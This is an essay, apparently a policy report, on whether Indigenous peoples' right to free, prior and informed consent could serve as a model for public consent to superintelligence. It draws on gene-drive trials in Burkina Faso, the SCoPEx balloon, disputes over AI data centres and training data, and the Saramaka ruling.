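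People who have not been born yet cannot be asked for their consent. The Expert Mechanism describes a people's decision as an assessment of its own best interests and those of future generations, so the living are expected to decide partly on their descendants' behalf. That responsibility is heavy for a mine and would be heavier for a technology that might permanently change who governs.

### Extending consent to local communities

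Several organisations have already extended FPIC to people who aren't Indigenous. FAO called its manual "An indigenous peoples' right and a good practice for local communities". It reasoned that involving local communities gives them a greater sense of ownership and helps guarantee their right to development. The organisations that helped FAO write the manual held that everyone a project affects has a right to take part in decisions in ways consistent with FPIC's principles. One of them, the charity ActionAid, wanted FPIC for all affected communities.

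Even so, FAO describes FPIC as a specific right of Indigenous peoples. A project manager who doesn't seek a non-Indigenous village's consent has ignored good advice, but has not necessarily violated a right to FPIC.

Some certification schemes make consent a condition of using their label. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies responsibly managed forests, has required a form of consent since 1994. FSC's (2021) guidelines call FPIC a specific right of Indigenous peoples but apply the same standard to local communities whose legal or customary rights forestry would affect. FSC's (2025) draft guide on remedying harm also includes local communities among those whose consent is needed. The Rainforest Alliance, which certifies farms, has a similar rule. Its *Guidance T* requires an FPIC process for anything that diminishes the land rights, resource rights or "collective interests"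 of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Both schemes are voluntary, so a company that finds the rule too demanding can choose not to be certified.

West African governments went further, at least on paper, when the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted common mining rules in May 2009. Under ECOWAS's *Directive C/DIR3/05/09 sur l'harmonisation des principes directeurs et des politiques* (2009), mining companies must obtain the free, prior and informed consent of local communities before they start exploring, and again before each later phase of mining and before the work that follows a mine's closure. The communities don't have to be Indigenous, though the directive's list of definitions has none for "local community".

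The directive gave member states until July 2014 to comply and relies on them to implement its rules. GhanaWeb's *Ghana Gazettes ECOWAS Directives on Mining Sector* (2011) reported that Ghana had published the directive as an official notice and was taking steps to make it law. According to MyJoyOnline, Hannah Owusu-Koranteng of WACAM, an association of communities affected by mining, has urged the government to bring FPIC into national law. Africa Policy Research Institute's *Harnessing ECOWAS’ Mineral Wealth* notes that Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso have withdrawn from ECOWAS. The directive shows that governments can accept a consent rule for people who aren't Indigenous, but it is much weaker evidence that a West African village can stop a mine.

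These rules support extending consent beyond Indigenous peoples, but not as far as the general public. They all cover people in a particular place, who would bear burdens that most others in their country would not. Superintelligence could affect everyone, so there would be no small group that needed protection from the rest of the country.

### The objection from Indigenous-rights bodies

The UN has three bodies devoted to Indigenous rights: the Expert Mechanism, the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues and the Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples. In their *Joint Statement by the UN Mechanisms of Indigenous Peoples* (July 2023), they objected to the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and local communities", which appears in many environmental agreements. They argued that Indigenous rights differ in nature and origin from those of other groups. They didn't want governments to group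 Indigenous peoples with "an undefined set of communities", and they asked UN agencies not to equate Indigenous peoples with minorities or vulnerable groups.

The three bodies met again in February 2024, at FAO's headquarters in Rome, and traced the habit back to the environmental agreements of 1992. The United Nations' *Outcome Document* (2024) from that meeting lists some practical consequences: combined data can hide the situation of Indigenous peoples or credit their contributions to other groups, and organisers may let Indigenous representatives take part only if they share the role with someone else. The three bodies want governments to treat Indigenous peoples as collective rights-holders rather than as one more group of stakeholders.

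Applying FPIC to the whole public would take the merger much further by putting Indigenous peoples in the same category as everyone else. An AI company might then claim to have met the standard by winning a national vote in which Indigenous voters were a small minority, and Indigenous peoples would have lost the separate say that FPIC exists to give them.

Supporters of extension can reply that nobody has to merge the two groups. Land is Life (2024), an Indigenous rights organisation, says the UN bodies' statements "do not seek to undermine" local communities. The three bodies object to treating different rights as the same, which is compatible with giving other people rights of their own. A public consent process could therefore have its own name and legal basis, while Indigenous peoples kept their separate claim to FPIC wherever superintelligence affected them as peoples.

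This answers most of the objection, but a risk remains even with a separate name. The World Bank Group has already put forward a weaker procedure with the same initials. If governments came to regard a referendum or an opinion poll as the normal way to obtain "consent", companies might offer Indigenous peoples something similar. Campaigners for public buy-in would do well to avoid calling their proposal FPIC.

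### The objection that citizens can already vote

The other main objection is that citizens of democracies don't need a new right of consent, because they elect the legislatures that could permit or ban superintelligence. The Expert Mechanism's reasoning gives this some support. It bases Indigenous peoples' right to participate on every citizen's right to take part in public affairs. UNDRIP adapts this right because states have often kept Indigenous peoples out of public life, for example through prejudice or by making citizenship papers hard for them to get. Most voters in a democracy have not been shut out in this way. A special consent process might give campaigners a second chance after they failed to persuade a parliament.

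Lazar and Pascal offer a partial reply. They accept that citizens may govern through representatives, but they argue that the public has not decided at all whether to build AGI. Debate has concentrated on guardrails and neglected that question. Some companies have invited public input, but those companies still control the agenda and decide where input is welcome. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning, which people chose to hold back, as evidence that a society can decide against developing a technology. They argue on democratic grounds and don't mention FPIC, so the demand for a public decision doesn't depend on the comparison with Indigenous peoples.

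FPIC adds a stricter standard for what counts as agreement. It requires an explicit statement, so a legislature that had failed to ban superintelligence would not have consented to it. A general election would not count as consent either if superintelligence was one issue among dozens. Defenders of parliament could answer that legislatures leave most technologies alone and that nobody regards this as a democratic failure. That answer is reasonable for most technologies, but less so for one that might displace the legislature.

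The objection is therefore an argument against creating a new institution in a country that already has a freely elected one. If parliament held an informed vote on whether to allow superintelligence, the people could be consenting through their own institutions. That vote would still be needed, and the objection doesn't address the consent of people abroad who would live with the result.

### Three meanings of applying FPIC

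A campaigner who wants to apply FPIC to superintelligence could be making a legal claim, a moral claim or a procedural one.

The evidence suggests that the general public does not already have a legal right to FPIC. According to Amnesty International, human rights bodies have so far applied the standard only to Indigenous peoples, although it has recently gained recognition for other rights-holders in specific circumstances. Everyone else has rights to participate, but these usually don't include a right to give or withhold consent. Even so, Amnesty International says that a project with severe enough effects may have to be cancelled if rights-holders don't agree. But this is guidance on assessing government decisions that threaten human rights, and it would be a stretch to read it as a general right to stop an AI company. Indigenous peoples are the exception, because they could invoke FPIC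 itself.

Some of the moral reasons for FPIC also support a public right to decide on superintelligence. Every people has a right to self-determination, and many people have very little power over AI developers. But FPIC is also justified as a remedy for racial discrimination and by the right to land, and these reasons don't extend to the public in the same way, so the public's moral case is narrower than that of Indigenous peoples. The public's case also depends on superintelligence being as consequential as campaigners expect.

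The best-supported claim is the procedural one, that FPIC contains useful steps for anyone seeking collective agreement, whatever their legal duties. FAO recommends the process for local communities, and certification schemes require it of companies that want their labels. George and colleagues ask what it would mean for researchers to follow FPIC's principles whether or not the law requires it. An AI developer or a government could follow the same steps without claiming that the public is an Indigenous people.

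Borrowing only FPIC's procedure leaves out the reason a refusal should bind the government. That reason has to come from the moral argument about self-determination, or from a law that makes the public's answer binding. George and colleagues report critics' concern that consultations sometimes pass for FPIC while giving communities no power over the decision.

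## Technologies to which the standard has already been applied

Researchers and campaigners have argued about consent to technologies whose effects would spread far beyond the place where they were used. Gene drives spread engineered genes through wild animal populations, and solar geoengineering would cool the whole planet by reflecting sunlight. In both cases the argument began before anyone had used the technology at full scale, and the same is true of superintelligence. AI has also led to disputes over consent to data centres on Indigenous land and to the use of Indigenous data to train models.

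### Gene drives and the biodiversity convention

An animal normally passes a given version of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so an engineered version can become common throughout a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria by making mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite or by reducing their numbers. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and Africa bore 95 per cent of the burden, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Refusing a gene drive that worked could therefore lead to far more deaths than refusing a mine.

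The Convention on Biological Diversity is a treaty that nearly every country has joined. In December 2017 its expert group on synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, concluded that the FPIC of Indigenous peoples and local communities "might be warranted" before any release of gene-drive organisms that might affect their knowledge, livelihoods or use of land and water.

The treaty's members discussed the question in Egypt in November 2018. Some campaigners wanted a moratorium on releases, but the members instead agreed that governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. They also added a clause on consent.

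The consent clause in the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision 14/19 is weakened by its qualifications. It applies only "where appropriate" and "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation", so a government without a consent law could argue that the clause does not apply to it. It allows "approval and involvement" as an alternative to consent. It also refers to consent being "sought or obtained", which, read literally, would allow a developer to ask a community, be refused and go ahead.

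Campaigners still called the decision a landmark, according to IP-Watch (2018). It quoted Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which monitors new technologies, as saying that the decision put controls on gene drives. In Project Syndicate, the journalist Zahra Moloo described the decision as requiring developers to obtain FPIC, which is more than the text supports.

Later statements were firmer. In 2019 the Convention's expert group advised that consent should be sought for applications that might affect communities' livelihoods or land. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, stated in a draft that consent "must be obtained". But as George and colleagues point out, the Convention contains no guidance on how to carry out FPIC, and the requirement becomes enforceable only when countries write it into their own laws.

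IUCN (2025) included a section on FPIC in its resolution on synthetic biology. In 2024, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research. They adopted another decision on synthetic biology in October 2026, according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

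George and colleagues tried to give researchers more definite guidance. They want developers to be as open about risks and uncertainties as about benefits, to discuss the alternatives, including doing nothing, and to seek consent repeatedly as a project develops. Their most demanding proposal is that communities help choose the research goals and design the technology, ideally starting when it is only an idea. Developers may not want to share that much power, but George and colleagues argue that a community is less likely to withdraw consent suddenly if it has been able to raise concerns along the way.

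Mice Against Ticks is a project to reduce Lyme disease around Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts, by releasing genetically engineered mice. The researchers sought the islanders' consent before developing the mouse, and residents joined steering committees to guide the research. Their involvement led the team to drop the idea of a local gene drive and choose another method. The same approach may be harder elsewhere, because the islanders were closer to the researchers in wealth and culture than most communities facing a gene drive would be.

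George and colleagues also describe a problem that greater openness would not solve. Regulators need data on how a gene drive behaves in the wild, but researchers may be able to collect it only by releasing one. A community asked to approve the first release would then have to decide without that data. Superintelligence could pose the same problem if developers can learn how it behaves only by building it.

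### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium that began in 2012, has made one of the most detailed attempts to get a community's agreement. Most of its $173 million in funding has come from the Gates Foundation, according to Semafor. It planned to work towards a gene drive in stages, starting with modified mosquitoes that could not spread their genes.

In July 2019 the consortium released about 6,400 sterile, genetically modified male mosquitoes in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds in western Burkina Faso. The researchers wanted to learn how long the males survived and how far they flew. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive and were not meant to reduce malaria.

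*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) is the project's own account of how the village of Bana agreed to the release. The team first held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how the village made decisions. It developed a glossary with residents, because some concepts had no direct translation into the local language, and explained the plan with pictures and a play. Residents and researchers listed people who could speak for the village, checked the list with women, young people and ethnic minorities, then put it to a meeting of the whole village. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed an acceptance form as the village's representatives.

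The team surveyed Bana's households four months before the release. Of the 148 people who answered, 143 agreed with the research taking place in their village. But only a little over half of those asked could describe the release and explain that the males would have no offspring, though the rest knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. Most of those interviewed were heads of household, usually the oldest member of the family, but Pare Toe and colleagues report that minorities and other groups with less say held similar views to everyone else.

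Moloo doubted that the villages had consented. In Project Syndicate, she described two trips to the area before the release. Political leaders in the centre of Bana knew about the project and were hostile to her. People on the outskirts talked more freely but knew much less, and Target Malaria was their only source of information. Officials in Nasso, a nearby village, had met the project's staff but still had questions about possible harm. Several people wanted the release halted until someone had properly investigated the risks.

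Neither account is independent. The project's staff wrote one and carried out the survey behind it, while Moloo made her first visit with two activists. Her interviews also can't show how common the doubts were. The accounts agree that people in Souroukoudingan, the project's other field site, and in the wider region understood the plans less well than people in Bana, as an audit by the project found in 2017. The project says it then gave them more information and that later checks confirmed an improvement.

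Moloo also noticed that Target Malaria preferred terms such as "community acceptance" to "consent". The consortium had argued that "it's not logistically possible to obtain consent from each and every person affected". *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* (Singh, 2019) explains that, under World Health Organization guidance, living near a release does not by itself make a person's individual consent necessary. Researchers do need consent from people they interview for data or whose homes they search for mosquitoes. For the release itself, the guidance calls for community authorisation and government permission. This is a reasonable answer to a demand for everyone's consent, but it doesn't address Moloo's complaint that too few people had taken part in an informed debate.

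The next stage used fertile males whose offspring were almost all male, still without a gene drive. By July 2025 two government agencies and a national ethics committee had approved a release, and the villages at the field sites had agreed, according to Target Malaria. On 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 of these males in Souroukoudingan.

A week later the police raided the institute in Bobo-Dioulasso that ran the project. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that officers searched the scientists and their vehicles in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets. On 22 August the science ministry announced that it had ended all of Target Malaria's activities in the country. Scientists killed the mosquitoes left in the laboratory, and the government sent a team to spray insecticide in the village.

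The government's statement did not make its reasons for the shutdown clear, according to Semafor. APA News reported that a Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release, but this doesn't show that the criticism led to the shutdown. The shutdown also doesn't prove that the villages had never really agreed.

Disputes about FPIC usually involve a government that ignores a community's refusal. In Souroukoudingan, however, the government cancelled a project that the community had accepted. This didn't necessarily breach the standard, because a right to refuse a project doesn't include a right to have it. Under a similar standard for superintelligence, a government could still prohibit a system that most voters wanted, for example because scientists thought it was unsafe.

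Target Malaria said it respected the government's decision and would continue its research. It also works in Ghana and Uganda, although *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the shutdown disrupted the Ugandan scientists' plans. Other researchers are also continuing their work. In June 2026, scientists at a conference in Tanzania described gene drive mosquitoes as a promising tool for eliminating malaria there, according to *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (allAfrica, 2026).

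### Consent when an organism crosses borders

Target Malaria's *Our community agreement model* (2023) separates "release" communities from "monitoring" communities. People living where the release would happen decide whether to allow it. People outside that area receive information, but the project asks for their agreement only to activities such as collecting mosquitoes. The model covers fertile mosquitoes that have no gene drive. These can leave descendants, but the project describes its pre-gene-drive strains as self-limiting, so the division is easier to defend than it would be for a gene drive.

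Gene drives are designed to spread. Winds can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles, as Moloo points out, so a release could affect people far away in another country. Suppose one village wants a gene drive because malaria is killing its children, and the next village refuses because it doesn't trust the technology. If the first village's consent is enough, the second will get the mosquitoes anyway, but if both must agree, the second can deny the first a way to protect its children. Under either rule, one village could reasonably complain that the other had decided for it.

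Seeking consent from a larger group only partly solves the problem. A vote across all the villages would produce a decision, but it could impose the gene drive on a community that had refused, which FPIC is meant to prevent. National governments could decide instead, but no government can consent for a neighboring country. *Laying the foundations for a community agreement framework for gene drive research*, published in Gates Open Research, raises but does not answer the question of what to do when a trial covers so many people that they amount to several communities.

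Consent to a gene drive is also hard to take back. A mining company can stop digging if a community refuses to renew its agreement, but the community can't recall a gene that is already spreading through wild mosquitoes. Asking for consent at each stage therefore protects people only until the first release that can sustain itself. Connolly and colleagues (2024) discussed the first field trials of low-threshold gene drives, which can spread from small releases, as an ambition for the following five years.

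Engineers could avoid some of these problems by designing a gene drive that stays in one area or dies out. Each community could then decide mostly for itself, but a confined gene drive would probably need more releases to protect the same number of people.

Superintelligence would raise the same problem if its effects were as large as campaigners expect. A country that refused it could block the developer's services at home more easily than it could keep out mosquitoes, but it could not block the effects of a rival army using the system or of a system that nobody controlled. If each country consented separately, the first to agree would then decide for all of them. A less capable system might be easier to confine, so national consent could work for some advanced AI even if it failed for superintelligence.

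### The balloon flight that Sweden did not host

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. One method is to put fine particles into the stratosphere, where winds would carry them around the world. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a Harvard project led by Frank Keutsch and involving the physicist David Keith, planned to study how such particles behave. A balloon would release up to about two kilograms of material, such as calcium carbonate, some 20 kilometres up.

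The team first wanted to test the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles. It arranged a flight for June 2021 with the Swedish Space Corporation, which has a launch site near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The site is in the homeland of the Sami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and part of Russia.

In February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents Sami organisations, and three Swedish environmental groups sent an open letter to the project's advisory committee. They objected that the organisers had arranged the flight without talking to the Sami or to others in Sweden. They also opposed the technology itself, arguing that it could have catastrophic effects and weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

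The following month, the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight with Harvard's agreement, after discussions with experts and others. The advisory committee recommended suspending equipment tests in Sweden until it had held a public engagement process that included Indigenous people. The test never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. No court had ruled that the flight needed Sami consent.

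The flight's physical effects alone gave little reason to require consent. The launch site regularly sends up research balloons, and this one would have released nothing. The later experiment would have used only a tiny amount of material. In 2010, the members of the biodiversity convention had asked governments to avoid geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, but made an exception for small-scale research in controlled settings.

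The Saami Council's case was about the purpose of the flight. The researchers needed a working balloon for their experiment, which would have helped people judge whether solar geoengineering was feasible. If communities can object only when a step is dangerous in itself, they may have to wait until scientists have built the technology and governments have started to rely on it, when a refusal would be much harder to act on.

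A consent rule based on where research might lead would be very hard to limit. Climate models can help people plan geoengineering, but few people think modellers need permission from everyone a future project might affect. Research may also reveal that a technology is dangerous, so a community that blocked the research could leave later decision-makers, including itself, with less information.

Whether the public should be consulted about a test, or asked for consent, seems to depend more on how closely the test is tied to later use than on its own risks or its most distant possible result. The case for consultation is stronger for a flight designed for a particular geoengineering experiment than for general climate research, though the case for consent is probably weaker than for a particle release large enough to change the weather. Target Malaria's sterile mosquitoes were also a low-risk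 step towards a much more powerful technology, and the project asked people in Bana about them. Its 2023 model commits it to telling communities about its ultimate research objectives. A developer of superintelligence could likewise tell the public what a training run was preparing for, even if the resulting system was harmless.

The Sami had influence over SCoPEx partly because the balloon would have taken off from their homeland. Solar geoengineering could also change rainfall for farmers in India or West Africa, but they had no launch to refuse because none was planned on their land. A refusal in one place also does not stop launches elsewhere. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without the government's permission, and in January 2023 Mexico said it would ban such experiments. The location of the work is therefore a poor basis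 for deciding who may refuse a technology with worldwide effects.

### Data centres on Indigenous land

AI depends on buildings, land, electricity and water, so parts of the industry already fall within the ordinary scope of FPIC. Article 32 of UNDRIP, which covers projects, applies to a data centre much as it does to a power station, whether or not the data centre is used to train a superintelligence.

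In December 2024 the Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary announced plans for Wonder Valley, a complex of AI data centres in northern Alberta with its own gas-fired power. He planned to expand it to 7.5 gigawatts, several times the output of a large power station. In January 2025 Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected in an open letter to Alberta's premier that the Nation had not been consulted about a project on its traditional territory. He also raised concerns about water.

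Prior consent requires talks at the design stage, so a developer can't wait until it has a detailed design to hold them, even if its announcement wasn't a final decision. Once a developer has chosen a site and promoted it to investors, a community may find it much harder to change the project's location or size. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that could affect their rights, but that duty doesn't normally give them a veto.

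A project can also affect an Indigenous people without being on their land. In western New York, the company Stream proposed a large data centre in an industrial park beside the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation. The Nation feared that noise and pollution would damage the Big Woods, a forest where its members hunt and gather medicinal plants. In 2025 it challenged the local development agency's approval of the project in court. The agency withdrew the approval, and Stream later proposed a larger project.

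The Nation's lawsuit relied on New York's rules for environmental review, not on a right to refuse the data centre. Those rules let the Nation challenge how the agency had made its decision, but an agency that loses such a case can often repeat the review and approve the project again.

Indigenous peoples can also use their authority to accept data centres. The Woodland Cree First Nation, also in northern Alberta, has backed plans for one as a partner. A people that owns part of a project can influence its design and share in the profits, which a right of refusal alone does not guarantee.

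Disputes over data centres are easier to settle than those over gene drives, because a data centre stays where its owner builds it and most of its noise and water use is local. For the same reason, settling them can't decide the future of AI. Developers could build on other land if every Indigenous people refused, and a people that accepted a data centre would not have consented to the AI models on anyone else's behalf.

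### Indigenous data in AI training

Many Indigenous peoples assert data sovereignty, the right to govern the collection and use of data about their people, languages and lands. Grist reports that Indigenous organisations want this right and FPIC addressed before anyone considers applications of synthetic biology research. The same demand applies to AI, because developers can train a model on recordings of a language or descriptions of traditional medicine without visiting the people they came from.

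Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has made one of the clearest claims of this kind. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system and kept control of them under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which is meant to ensure that any use benefits Māori.

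In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including roughly 1,400 hours that OpenAI classified as Māori. Members of Te Hiku's team objected in 2023, asking where the recordings had come from and what right OpenAI had to use them. They compared taking data to taking land.

Putting a recording online for other people to hear is different from agreeing that a company may train a model on it, though OpenAI could argue that people had already made the audio public. It could also argue that a model which understands Māori may help its speakers. That benefit could be real, especially for a language that technology companies have often neglected, but Te Hiku's own system shows that Māori did not have to give up control of their recordings to get speech recognition.

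UNDRIP offers some support for Te Hiku's position. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control and protect their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and article 11 calls for redress when others take cultural or intellectual property without FPIC. Copyright law fits these claims badly because it usually protects individual authors or companies for a limited time, while a people may regard a story as belonging to all its members indefinitely.

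In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. To follow them, a developer would have to find out which people had authority over a dataset, explain what the model was for and agree on how the people would benefit. The principles are voluntary, so they give a people no direct way to stop a developer that ignores them.

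Training a model, like releasing a gene drive, is difficult to undo. A company can delete its copy of a recording, but removing what a model learned from it may require retraining. The company also can't recall copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, and Whisper's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, are public. Consent therefore has to come before training to give a people much control.

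Even a fully enforced right over data would be narrower than a right to refuse superintelligence. A developer could leave out every recording and text that Indigenous peoples asked it to exclude, and still train a very capable system on the rest. Those peoples would have prevented unauthorized use of their knowledge, but they would still have to live with whatever the system did.

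## Matching the strength of consent to the size of the project

Indigenous peoples have more say over some projects that affect them than over others. A government that wants to repair a bridge on their land may only have to consult them, but one that wants to move them off the land needs their consent. Most projects fall in between, and courts and UN experts have developed rules for deciding which duty applies. The best-known ruling concerned a dispute over logging in Suriname.

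### The concessions on Saramaka land

The Saramaka are descendants of enslaved Africans who escaped into the forests of Suriname. They fought the Dutch colonists for nearly a century and in 1762 signed a peace treaty that recognised their freedom and territory, according to the LSE Latin America and Caribbean blog (2018). But under Suriname's current constitution, land without a formal title belongs to the state.

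Between 1997 and 2004 the government issued at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions in Saramaka territory, some of them to foreign companies. A district commissioner later testified that he had not needed to consult anyone about the logging, because nobody had reported traditional Saramaka sites in the area. He would have held consultations only if there had been sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots.

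The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the Saramaka in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* in November 2007. Maps showed that they hunted, fished and gathered forest products throughout the logging concessions. They had received nothing for the timber, and the loggers' badly built bridges had blocked the creeks, which cut off drinking water and turned parts of the forest into swamp. Robert Goodland, an expert witness who had visited the area, described "among the worst planned, most damaging and wasteful logging possible".

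The Saramaka are not Indigenous to Suriname, but the court gave them the same protection as Indigenous peoples because they had their own customs and a deep attachment to their territory. This helps the argument for extending consent beyond Indigenous peoples, but only a little, because the court relied on features that the general public doesn't share.

### The three safeguards and the consent rule

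The ruling rests on the right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applies to land that a people holds collectively. A state may restrict this right if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary and proportionate, and serves a legitimate aim in a democratic society. Before it grants a concession on Saramaka land, the state must also provide three safeguards:

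- *Participation.* The state consults the Saramaka in good faith from the early stages of the plan, in line with their customs and with the aim of reaching an agreement.
- *Benefit-sharing.* The Saramaka receive a reasonable share of what the project earns.
- *Impact assessment.* Independent and technically capable bodies study the environmental and social effects before the state grants the concession.

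Suriname had provided none of these safeguards for the logging or the small-scale gold mining. The Saramaka had not traditionally used gold, but the court applied the safeguards to gold mining anyway because it would affect the rivers they did use.

The court held that for the largest projects, the state must also obtain the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent. Suriname itself had argued that the level of consultation was "obviously a function of the nature and content of the rights" at stake. The court agreed, and concluded that consultation is not sufficient when enough is at stake.

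The court did not say how large a project must be to require consent. One passage refers to large-scale projects with "a major impact" within the territory, and another to plans that may have "a profound impact" on property rights over a large part of it. A company whose mine would ruin one valley out of ten could argue that the mine met the first test but not the second. The court also did not have to apply the consent rule to an actual project, because no large-scale mining had taken place on Saramaka land. The violations it found were failures to provide the three safeguards.

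Suriname has done little to carry out the ruling. The Saramaka still had no title to their land when the court checked in 2011, and the government had kept granting concessions there, according to ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname*. Little had changed by 2017, according to Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*.

### The survival limit

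The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ruled that, even for a legitimate purpose, the state may not restrict the Saramaka's use of their land in a way that denies their survival as a tribal people.

In March 2008 Suriname asked the court how much damage this rule allowed, and warned that an unbalanced reading could obstruct the country's development. The Saramaka's representatives thought Suriname had misread the rule as forbidding only projects that endangered lives. The court replied that August in a second judgment, *Caso del Pueblo Saramaka vs. Surinam* (2008). It explained that survival in this rule means much more than physical survival, and includes the Saramaka's ability to maintain their relationship with their territory and to keep their own customs, economy and beliefs. The acceptable damage could vary from case to case, but could never deny them that ability. Assessors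 also had to consider the combined effect of existing and proposed projects, because several concessions that were tolerable separately might together destroy a way of life.

Neither judgment makes clear whether the Saramaka could waive the limit by consenting. The court describes the safeguards as ways to ensure that a project does not deny the people's survival. This suggests that a state should not approve a project that would clearly deny it, even with a signed agreement. But the limit restricts the state. If the Saramaka freely decided to sell their forest and move to the city, it would be strange to stop them with a rule meant to protect them.

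Saramaka custom restricts what one part of the people may agree to. Each of the twelve clans manages its own land, but none may sell it, because the territory ultimately belongs to all Saramaka. The clans normally stay out of one another's affairs, but they may object when one clan's decision would affect everyone.

### Anaya's presumption, the sliding scale and the fixed triggers

In 2009, Special Rapporteur James Anaya proposed a more general rule in the United Nations' *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples*. If a measure would have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives or territories, there is "a strong presumption" that it should not go ahead without their consent. Good enough reasons can overturn this presumption, but the government has to provide them. Anaya added that in certain contexts the presumption "may harden into a prohibition".

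Anaya did not think this gave Indigenous peoples a general veto, and he advised them to avoid inflexible positions when a proposal serves a legitimate public interest.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples adopted a firmer rule in 2018. The Mechanism cites Anaya's report but treats consent as a requirement rather than a presumption whenever a project is likely to have a significant, direct impact. It describes a sliding scale, on which a people is owed more participation the more a project affects its rights. The size of the effect depends on the project's nature, scale, duration and long-term impact. Assessors should also take account of earlier encroachments and historical injustices. They should start from the affected people's own view of the harm, whereas under PS7 the company makes the first judgement.

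Developers can argue about where a project falls on a sliding scale. Fixed triggers, which are effects that always require consent, leave less room for argument. Anaya found two in UNDRIP, relocation and toxic waste. Colombia's Constitutional Court recognises both and adds a third, a risk to the affected group's existence. A company can still dispute whether its dam would displace anyone, but if it admits that the dam would, it can't avoid the consent requirement by calling the displacement minor.

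### Four projects on the scale

The ratings in this table are illustrative, since the Expert Mechanism does not assign scores. The road, mine and dam are imaginary projects on Indigenous land. The last row is based on the assumption that superintelligence is possible and that campaigners' fears about it are plausible.

| Project | Nature | Scale | Duration | Long-term impact | Fixed trigger | Participation owed |
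|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small road | Clears a strip of forest | Low | Decades, though traffic is light | Low | None | Consultation |
| Large mine | Digs up hunting land and uses river water | High | Decades | High, since pollution may outlast the mine | None, unless it stores toxic waste there or displaces people | Consent |
| Dam that relocates a village | Floods homes and graves | Total for the village | Permanent | High | Relocation | Consent |
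| Superintelligence | Could take over decisions that people now make | Everyone | Possibly permanent | Could include extinction | Risk to a group's existence | Consent, if consent is enough |

Under the *Saramaka* ruling, the people living along the road would also have a right to an independent impact assessment and a share of any benefits. The road's rating could rise if it opened the forest to loggers or were the fifth road through the same hunting ground.

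The dam might flood less land than the mine damages, but the relocation alone determines how strong the consent must be. A dam built in 1963 flooded half of the Saramaka's territory, according to Both ENDS.

The mine and superintelligence both require consent, the highest level on the scale, although the mine might poison a river and superintelligence might kill everyone. Someone who thinks superintelligence calls for more than a mine would have to make the consent itself more demanding, for example by raising the voting threshold, or add a separate condition.

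### Whether consent would be enough

The survival limit could be a model for a separate condition. If a project might destroy the people deciding on it, their agreement may not be enough. Consent under FPIC has to remain open to review, and nobody could review a decision that had led to extinction. Those who agreed would also be risking the lives of those who refused and of children too young to be asked. Under the Saramaka rule about clan land, other countries would also have a reason to object when one country's decision put all of them at risk.

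The Statement on Superintelligence already has a separate condition of this kind, since it asks for a scientific consensus on safety as well as public buy-in. The two conditions deal with different problems. A referendum can't make a dangerous system safe, and people might reject even a perfectly controllable system because it would leave them with no work or no influence over their government.

The Statement's safety condition serves much the same purpose as the impact assessment and survival limit in *Saramaka*, but it is less specific about who judges safety. The Saramaka's assessors must be independent, whereas a "broad scientific consensus" could include many scientists who work for AI companies. The Saramaka also receive the results before they decide, so that they can accept a plan knowingly. The Statement does not order its two conditions, but by the same reasoning the safety finding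 should probably come first, because a public that voted without it would lack the most important fact.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns the Statement's prohibition into a detailed proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI and restricts some research. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The proposal follows the Statement's safety condition much more closely than its condition of public buy-in.

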